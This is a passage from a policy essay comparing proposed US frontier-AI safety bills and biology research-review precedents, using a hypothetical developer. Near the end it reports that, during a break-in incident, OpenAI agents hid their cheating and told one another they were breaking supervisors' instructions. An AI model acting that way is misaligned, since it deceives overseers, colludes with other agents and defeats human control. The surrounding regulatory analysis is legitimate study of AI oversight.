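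None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In September, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI bill ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

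### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill doesn't require approval before training or release, but a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to build or operate a frontier model. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, and the bill doesn't let officials reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous.

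Serious scrutiny is reserved for developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. If Corrin grew big enough to qualify, its verifier would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on the risks from both released models and internal use. The report would go to Corrin and the government at the same time, so Corrin couldn't negotiate over the wording before the government sees it.

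If the verifier finds a problem, Corrin has 14 days to describe how it will respond. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and Corrin must report to the government within 30 days of receiving the original findings. Corrin can keep using the model throughout, and the verifier can't order it to stop. But if the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

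Verifiers apply an unusual standard, under which a developer passes if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Corrin's model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so Corrin passes easily. Few people would accept a 1% chance of such a disaster from a power station. Much of the benefit might also go to Corrin and its customers, while everyone would bear the risk.

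The bill counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the bill's June draft, unlike the state laws, had no single-incident requirement. Under the single-incident requirement, the risk of a model helping criminals commit 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each might not count, even though the total damage would be $2 billion.

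Verifiers would have mixed incentives. The developer chooses and pays them, which encourages leniency. But a verifier can lose its licence if a model it has approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. Losing its licence would be its main risk, because it would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

The duty to hire a verifier would also never begin if the Commerce Department never licensed one. It begins, at the earliest, one year after the department first licenses a verifier that has room for a client. The department has 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the bill sets no date for the first licence.

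### Emergency orders

Under the July text, only the commerce secretary can stop a project, whether during development, internal use or release. Doing so requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition is ambiguous because a risk can be present now even if the disaster would come years later. A cautious secretary could read the phrase broadly, and a company would surely argue in court for the narrow reading.

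Suppose the secretary serves Corrin with a provisional order on 1 October. Corrin normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. The order must describe the risk, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. If Corrin asks for a hearing that day, the secretary has until 31 October to hold one and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The order lasts at most 45 days. To keep Corrin's model shut down after that, the secretary needs a final order, which requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days.

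The secretary could renew a final order any number of times, but would need to make a new finding based on the current facts every three months. Repeated renewals could turn an emergency power into something close to a ban. Breaking an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison. An order would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

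The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office stresses the hearing, the secretary's burden of proof and the right to go to court. These are clear improvements on Anthropic's treatment in June, but they would have helped less than one might expect. A shutdown of nearly three weeks could begin and end before the secretary had to decide anything at a hearing. Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed. Anthropic could have asked the secretary to lift the order and received an answer within 14 days, and Congress would have received a copy within three. But the secretary would have to publish only final orders and decisions to lift an order, so the public might never see a provisional order that simply expired.

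The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out using export law for this purpose. But the bill might not have protected Anthropic if officials had given another reason, such as keeping a technology away from foreign governments.

Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill therefore apparently would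 not have let the department order a slowdown or shutdown after the break-in that prompted it.

### What the states could still do

The July text would also have barred states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It counted any requirement to get approval before training or releasing a model as an audit duty, so a state apparently could not have created its own licence to guard against catastrophes. The June draft's limits on states were even broader. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall (Bullock, 2026).

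Trahan announced a revised version on 19 November that would override only state laws that protect people less than the bill does. Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. The revised version has no binding federal safety standards, which could make it harder to justify blocking a model because the government could not point to a standard the model had failed.

### Approval before release or internal use

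Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, and private verifiers would do the assessments. If Corrin's verifier found the evidence incomplete, Corrin would have to improve it or wait, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it could release the model and argue its case later.

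Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act would require a government test before a company uses a model internally. The evaluators would work inside the companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties.

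Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Maloy says companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The main weakness is the timetable. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months, long enough for Corrin to complete four of its four-month training runs.

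Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would go further than either bill by licensing the companies themselves. Smaller AI companies would need a charter from a new federal authority, and a company worth $1 billion or more would need one from Congress, with a new approval every ten years. High-risk systems would also have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company". This omission is serious because a company without a charter could not operate.

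### Anthropic's proposal to let a judge decide

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, the Commerce Department could not block a model directly. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

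After June, Anthropic had an obvious reason to want this. A judge has no stake in the government's disputes with a company, and the company could respond to the evidence before losing its product. The draft also has provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research that Hashim considers better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's draft makes it difficult for the government to refuse permission. The model would stay available until the government won in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an emergency order takes effect when the company receives it and stays in force during a lawsuit unless the court decides otherwise. A court can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Judges can act within days in an emergency, so the delay under Anthropic's draft need not be long. The bigger difficulty is that a judge without technical training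 would have to decide whether a model is likely to cause a catastrophe, without relying on the government's experts.

The court would also have to consider how much a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A sensible judge would presumably do so anyway, but the wording still favours the developer. The rules on evaluators also favour the developer, because evaluators could certify themselves and would not have to meet any federal standard. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

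The draft would override state frontier safety laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

### When the reviewer does nothing

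The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make review compulsory but approval the default. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

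If Corrin submits its model on 1 September, the NSA has until 1 October to review it, or 31 October with the extension. Corrin generally can't release the model until it has carried out the NSA's recommendations, but it may do so if the government doesn't finish the review in time. Under the MONITOR Act, Corrin would still have to wait in November.

How much this matters depends on how many reviewers there are. Suppose five developers each submit three models a year and the agency can properly review ten. Under default approval, developers release five models a year without a finished review, and nobody can be sure those five are harmless. Under default refusal, the queue grows by five models a year. After three years it holds 15, and a new submission has to wait a year and a half, which makes the licence something like a temporary ban that no legislature voted for.

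The think tank Third Way, in *Check Before Launch*, supports compulsory vetting and suggests it could be done by private verifiers or through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations don't have the capacity or the security clearances to replace government reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that CAISI's power over releases would likewise depend on having enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. But it suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

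Default refusal gives developers a reason to want a well-funded reviewer, because every delay holds them up. Under default approval, they benefit if the reviewer is understaffed, and they may be tempted to submit documents late or in unmanageable quantities. A law can reduce that temptation by starting the review period only when the file is complete and pausing it whenever the reviewer is waiting for an answer from the developer.

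## Ethics review, and how biology has used bans and reviews

Safety reviewers estimate how likely a project is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. An ethics committee also has to decide whether anyone should do the work, who would bear the risk, and whether those people agreed to it. Suppose a drug company wants to test a baldness treatment that will kill about one volunteer in 10,000. Safety reviewers can estimate that death rate. The ethics committee has to decide whether treating baldness justifies the risk, and whether the company is recruiting mostly people who badly need the money.

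Consent is a much harder problem for Corrin, the hypothetical AI company from earlier sections. If its next model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, everyone shares the risk without having been asked to consent. An ethics committee can't collect consent forms from eight billion people. The nearest substitute is a decision by a legislature or another body that represents the people at risk. A committee inside Corrin could give useful advice but could not consent for the public.

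### Review boards for research on people

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) has to approve most publicly funded research on people before it starts. The system grew out of the Belmont Report of 1979, which responded to abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Federal regulations called the Common Rule turned these principles into procedures. Researchers also have to go back to the board if their plan changes. Boards rarely reject a project, but they often send it back with comments.

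Most AI training falls outside this system. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that the Common Rule covers research about human subjects, and that boards such as Stanford's regard a study of an algorithm as research about the algorithm. Even when a board has jurisdiction, under federal rules it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", which are the main worry with a frontier model. The boards also began as a condition of taking public money, and Corrin takes none. If Corrin asked a university to test whether its model helps 500 volunteers with laboratory work, the university's board would probably check that the volunteers were safe, but it would have no say over the training run.

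Extending the boards' powers to AI training would not guarantee serious scrutiny. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and suggest that committees also review finished projects. Such a review could not undo an AI catastrophe, but it would show whether developers' forecasts were accurate, which would help with the next application.

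Some AI conferences review the ethics of submitted papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and conditionally accepted several others. The organisers of another conference, ICLR, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. These reviews happen after the research is done, but the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme reviewed projects earlier. According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, its ethics procedure applied to every proposal in line for funding. Applicants filled in a checklist, and outside experts screened proposals that raised ethical issues.

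### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University started its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to cover harms to society that its institutional review board (IRB) did not consider. The designers wanted to tie the review to something AI researchers needed from the university, and chose grant money. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) agreed not to release funds until a project had completed the review.

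Applicants write a statement about the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the wider world. They also name principles for reducing those risks and turn the principles into specific design decisions. Bernstein and colleagues added this second requirement after early applicants listed problems and then argued that the problems were unlikely. HAI first uses scientific merit to pick the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel, from fields as different as medicine and philosophy, then read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying projects and asks some applicants to respond. It can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

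The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six large and 35 small. It asked for a response on all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Of the 35 lead researchers on the small projects, 23 answered a survey. Among those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because it included the review. Being "influenced" by the review can also mean very little. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. After discussion, the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper, and the panel accepted this, although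 it would do little to stop a company from building the same sensor without the protections.

Stanford HAI (2024) reports that the ESR had by then reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Panels found a risk of bias in 80% of HAI's projects and of deliberate misuse in 61%. One group of researchers, developing a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, realised that it could also help someone design a poison. They consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR. The ESR then began work on its own framework for misuse in biomedicine.

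So a review can raise awkward questions early without driving researchers away. But the ESR is closer to coaching than to licensing, and its record is little guide to how it would handle a developer that badly wanted to go ahead with a dangerous project. It has also handled much smaller sums than frontier AI involves. All the research it had covered by November 2024 cost less than half of the roughly $150 million that a single training run of 10^26 operations might cost at rental prices.

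### Whether to ban research that could create suffering

Training might also harm the model itself if the model can suffer, and a model can't consent before it exists. *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

The philosopher Metzinger starts from the principle that nobody should risk increasing the amount of suffering in the universe without very good reasons. Conscious machines could one day far outnumber people, so the increase might be enormous and irreversible. Nobody can calculate the risk yet, because there is no good theory of consciousness, nor any theory of suffering that applies to hardware as well as brains. He considers it unethical to run an incalculable risk of that size. He also expects a commercial temptation to build systems that suffer when they fail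 and can't switch the suffering off, because they might learn faster.

The proposed moratorium comes with a duty to fund research, and the results could end the ban before 2050 or extend it. Metzinger thinks a being can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, is in states it experiences as bad, and cannot see its self-model as merely a model. If engineers could reliably block one of these conditions in a system, then on his view it would not suffer, and the ban could shrink to cover only systems that might meet all four.

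The argument is strongest against projects that set out to build a conscious machine, which few people need. It is much weaker as a rule for frontier training, because of the word "knowingly". Corrin wants a model that writes code. If it never investigates whether the model might be conscious, it can say it didn't knowingly risk anything, while a competitor that studies the question carefully might have to stop. Metzinger also concedes that the research needed to understand artificial suffering may be the first to create it, so a strict ban could prevent researchers from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting the ban.

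*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the argument for a moratorium as a category error, meaning that it applies a concept to a kind of thing the concept doesn't fit. If machines can't suffer, there is nothing to ban, but nobody yet has the theory of consciousness needed to be sure that they can't.

In his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch prefers precautions in proportion to the evidence. He argues that once there is a realistic possibility that a being is sentient, people should discuss what protection it needs, without waiting for proof. He would have panels of ordinary citizens judge which precautions are proportionate. He thinks AI regulation should run ahead of current technology, since capabilities can change faster than laws, and he takes licensing and codes of practice seriously as alternatives to a blanket ban. Others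 who favour this approach want companies to assess their models for signs of sentience and plan how they would respond.

Acting in proportion to the evidence avoids giving up useful systems over a remote possibility, but it requires evidence that can change people's estimates, and such evidence is scarce for language models. In 2021, Birch led a review for the British government that looked for signs of sentience, such as tending a wound or giving up food to avoid pain, in octopuses, crabs and similar animals. Unlike an octopus, a language model has read millions of human descriptions of pain and can reproduce them whether or not it feels anything, and its developer can just as easily train it to deny having feelings. Birch calls this the gaming problem. Until somebody finds a better test, perhaps one that examines a model's internal workings, "in proportion to the evidence" could justify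 almost any policy, including doing nothing.

Both positions allow rules to change as evidence arrives, and both require somebody to study the question. They differ mostly over what to do while nobody knows the answer. A narrow ban on deliberately building systems that suffer, with precautions and oversight for everything else, would meet much of Metzinger's concern with fairly few drawbacks.

### The recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar

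Biologists have more experience than AI developers with stopping their own work. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off certain experiments, including those that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or joined bacterial DNA to that of animal viruses.

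The pause held for about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched the estimated risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed that a few experiments were too dangerous for anyone to do yet.

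The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. They are still in force, but in August NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research.

Asilomar, often cited as proof that scientists can regulate themselves, shows that a voluntary pause is possible when the people involved are few, know one another and expect it to be short. It also helped that the pause ended in graded rules under which scientists could resume work. But the participants dealt mainly with laboratory accidents and largely left aside weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. They also had much less money at stake than AI companies do. Genentech, the first big company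 to use recombinant DNA, was founded the year after the meeting.

### The US pause on risky virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new properties, for example by making a virus spread more easily between mammals. Supporters say it helps predict pandemics and design vaccines, while critics fear it could start a pandemic. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for certain such experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

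The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for reviewing such projects one at a time. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that HHS was the only agency to set up a review process. A funding agency had to refer a project for review if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. A committee then weighed the risks and benefits, but the funding agency made the final decision.

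*Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, from ASPR, the HHS office in charge of pandemic preparedness, lists only four projects. Two dated from 2013 and had lost funding for their risky experiments during the pause. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee approved the first three projects, and the third team then switched to methods that didn't involve enhanced pathogens.

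This could mean that few scientists wanted to do such work, or that the prospect of review deterred them, which would count as a success. It could also mean that agencies failed to refer projects. The Congressional Research Service found no public figures on withdrawn proposals, so it is hard to tell. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit for Congress, found gaps that might let research escape oversight. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* quotes its criticism that the referral rule allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations". GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) criticised HHS for not consistently disclosing how it weighed risks and benefits, or how many projects involved these pathogens.

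A broader review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Trump scrapped it by signing an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order directed officials to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write a new policy within 120 days, but the new policy took them 441 days.

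The resulting policy, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, combines a ban with a review trigger. It lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, or reviving an extinct one. A project can't get federal money if it could seriously damage society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. A project that only "could potentially" produce such an outcome can get funding after an independent body reviews it, which should happen within 90 days where practicable. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition of such research.

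In practice, the ban depends on the review. The independent body has to confirm that a project does not belong in the forbidden class, so somebody still has to judge each case near the boundary. According to a footnote, officials should also weigh the possible benefits for medicine when they judge the possible damage to society, which is the kind of balancing a ban is supposed to avoid.

How broadly the rules define the research they cover has mattered at least as much as whether they ban it or review it. The Chinese site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that officials suspended 40 projects in 2025, ten times as many as the old committee ever examined. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thought the new policy could be too lax or too strict because its wording leaves so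 much open.

The suspensions were still in place when the policy came out, and were to last until agencies had issued their guidance and set up the reviews. The policy gives agencies up to 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to do both. A suspension meant to last about four months could therefore last more than 20.

Microbiologists also object that a ban has its own risks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safer facilities and training rather than prohibiting research that could help detect and treat disease. This objection is fair for the tuberculosis suspensions but less convincing for a virus that could cause a pandemic, because one escape from a well-run laboratory might kill more people than the research would ever save.

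### The 14-day limit on embryo research

British law combines a ban and a review more neatly in its rules on human embryos. In 1984 a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended allowing scientists to study embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990. Research within the limit requires a licence from a regulator, which has to be satisfied that the project serves an approved purpose and needs to use embryos. The regulator can't license research past 14 days, however valuable it is.

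Around day 14 a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, which marks the future axis of the body. After this an embryo can't normally split into twins, so some people regard this point as the start of an individual. Others think an embryo deserves full protection from fertilisation onwards, and others would allow research for much longer. The committee couldn't settle that disagreement with evidence. It needed a limit that most people could accept and that an inspector could check by counting days. At least a dozen countries adopted the 14-day limit in law.

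For decades the limit hardly restricted research, because scientists couldn't keep embryos alive in the laboratory for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. It had begun to prevent research, for example into why many pregnancies fail in the third and fourth weeks.

In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many countries follow, removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It suggested that countries first hold a public discussion and, if there is broad support and the law permits, let specialised committees consider proposals case by case. The change did not override national laws. Britain kept its 14-day limit, though its regulator proposed in 2024 that Parliament extend it to 28 days.

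Critics could reasonably say that the limit moved as soon as it began to restrict research. Supporters of the change reply that the old limit was a compromise for its time, and that scientists had since learned enough to justify reopening it. Either way, the scientists who reached day 13 did what researchers under a ban should do when the facts change: they stopped and argued publicly for a new rule.

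### What carries over to AI training

Most of these rules rely on public money. A US laboratory that breaks the 2026 policy can lose its federal funding for up to five years, but the policy largely doesn't apply to laboratories that never take such funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law covers laboratory safety, and that privately funded research is mostly exempt unless it uses certain listed agents. Frontier AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so a similar rule would have little effect on them. The government could refuse to buy from companies that skip review, but it would need a law like Britain's embryo act to bind companies that don't want government contracts.

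AI is easier to supervise than biological research because fewer laboratories are involved. Biological research takes place in thousands of small laboratories, so the US policy relies on scientists to declare their own risky projects and lets the review body audit up to a quarter of the projects they say are not risky. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so a regulator could examine all of them. Having few participants also helped the pause of 1974. But an AI company that pauses alone may lose customers worth billions of dollars, whereas Berg's colleagues gave up a few months of experiments.

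Biology's rules also had time to work. Scientists did not come close to the 14-day limit for 32 years. AI thresholds become outdated much faster, and California's was already failing to cover most of Anthropic's new models in its first year in force. Officials took more than 14 months to write the new virus policy. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete would grow more than eightfold in that time. A pause on AI training until officials finished writing the rules might therefore be long by the industry's standards, even if they worked quickly.

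Biological materials are physical, which helps inspectors, who can count an embryo's days or look for a virus in a freezer. A large training run is also physical, and is probably easier to find than a small virology laboratory, but it produces a file that a thief can copy in hours. Neural networks also have no equivalent of the primitive streak to mark the point at which they become dangerous, and training compute is only a rough substitute. The US virus policy mostly leaves out the research most like AI development, since it doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even the design of a new pathogen, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part.

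One rule from that policy would transfer easily to AI. If scientists find partway through a project that it may fall into the forbidden class, they have to stop immediately and tell their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours, even if they didn't predict the result. Under this rule, if a test in May showed Corrin's half-trained model breaking into well-defended networks, the company would have to halt the run that day and report it by the next, instead of finishing in July and then asking for permission to use the model.

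## How prohibitions are written and how they could be lifted

Britain's embryo law forbids a specific act, has no expiry date and leaves any change to Parliament. People who want to prohibit some kinds of AI development have to make the same choices: what to forbid, for how long, who can lift the ban, and what evidence that would require. The main proposals differ on all of these.

| Proposal | What it forbids | For how long | Who could lift it, and when |
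|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The laboratories, after the minimum period |
| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until two conditions hold | Nobody named; after scientific consensus on safety and public support |
| Draft international agreement, 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some AI research | Possibly decades | A council led by the US and China, once development would be safe |
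| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Until new laws pass | Congress, by passing those laws |
| Sanders–Casar bill: the ban | Superintelligence | Permanently | Only Congress, by changing the law |
| Sanders–Casar bill: the pause | Developing systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Until a new department is running | The department, by hiring staff and writing rules |

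### The definition in the Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and narrowed its definition of superintelligence before introducing it on 23 September.

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as any system that someone could easily modify to do so. A press release from Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, instead described systems that "surpass human intelligence".

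By 23 September the sponsors had settled on covering systems that exceed human performance "across most domains", according to their second press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) similarly describes the bill text as covering a system that beats humans in most domains or tasks. A system that only matches human performance would therefore not be covered.

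The summary would have banned a system that matches but does not exceed human ability in every area, while the bill as introduced would allow it unless another part of the ban covered it. Researchers usually call such a system artificial general intelligence, and several companies are openly trying to build one.

The other half of the definition covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The September 3 summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example, but the later press release mentions only overthrowing it. A model that writes effective propaganda might undermine a government without being able to overthrow one, so the later wording is better.

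A system qualifies under the Sanders–Casar definition if it meets either half, so an AI that designs pandemic viruses could count as superintelligent even if it were very poor at everything else. The 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal instead requires a system to have "all of the characteristics" on a list (ETO AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Adding a characteristic to that list makes the definition narrower, whereas adding an alternative to the Sanders–Casar definition makes it broader.

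The statutory definition also matters because the word "superintelligence" is becoming less useful. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that American documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which would extend the term to systems as simple as spam filters.

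### Whether models already in use would be illegal

"Exceeds human performance in most domains" leaves open which humans and which domains. Suppose a regulator draws up 100 cognitive tasks, and Corrin, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, has a model that beats the average adult at 80 of them, the average professional in the relevant field at 55, and the best specialist at 15. The model is legal if the standard is the best specialist, but illegal if it is the average professional. If the regulator keeps the average professional as the standard but drops 12 of the 55 tasks on which the model beats that professional, the model wins at only 43 of the remaining 88, or 49%, and becomes legal.

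OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the sponsors published their summary. The model could plausibly meet even the stricter wording if it is compared with an average adult, since few adults can break into a hardened browser or work out why a laboratory procedure failed. It probably doesn't meet that wording if it is compared with leading specialists. It beat the passing mark OpenAI derived from experts' scores on laboratory problems, but it solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's hacking test.

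A separate clause is more likely to apply to today's models. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

Current models have at least some of these abilities. OpenAI already treats GPT-6 Astra as able to help novices with biological threats. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The phrase "deceive humans" is especially broad, because nearly any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one.

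Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' press release of 23 September does list hacking around restrictions, creating new viruses and automating AI research as things AI models can already do.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The new department could order a dangerous system's owner to modify it, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperative. According to the sponsors' summary, officials would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by changing it. But removing a model's ability to deceive is much harder than making it refuse certain requests, and nobody has shown how to do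 it reliably while keeping the model otherwise as useful.

The ban on superintelligence as introduced probably doesn't cover today's models, but the clause on precursors, read literally, covers the strongest of them and perhaps many weaker ones. The drafters could narrow that clause considerably by limiting it to models that, in standard tests, deceive their operators about the models' own actions, rather than covering every model that can deceive somebody.

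### Penalties

A company that broke the ban or the pause would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as forcing the company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a sentence the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

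According to Tom's Guide, certain company decision-makers, and people outside companies, would face prison terms if they violated the law recklessly. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. Requiring recklessness makes the ban fairer, because a developer can't be sure before training what a model will be able to do. Corrin's managers would have a good defence if they tested the model every month and stopped at the first sign of trouble, but not if they ignored their own staff's forecast that the model would exceed the legal limit.

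A recklessness standard can also give managers a reason not to ask for forecasts, since a manager who never asks can more easily claim not to have known about the risk. A duty to make forecasts and run tests would solve most of this problem, and the bill would move towards such a duty by having the department require development plans in advance.

### A pause that ends when a department opens

The pause would start as soon as the bill became law. According to Stan, it would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is "fully staffed" and has set clear rules. The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, so it would stop both of Corrin's projects: the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model and the larger run planned for 1 March.

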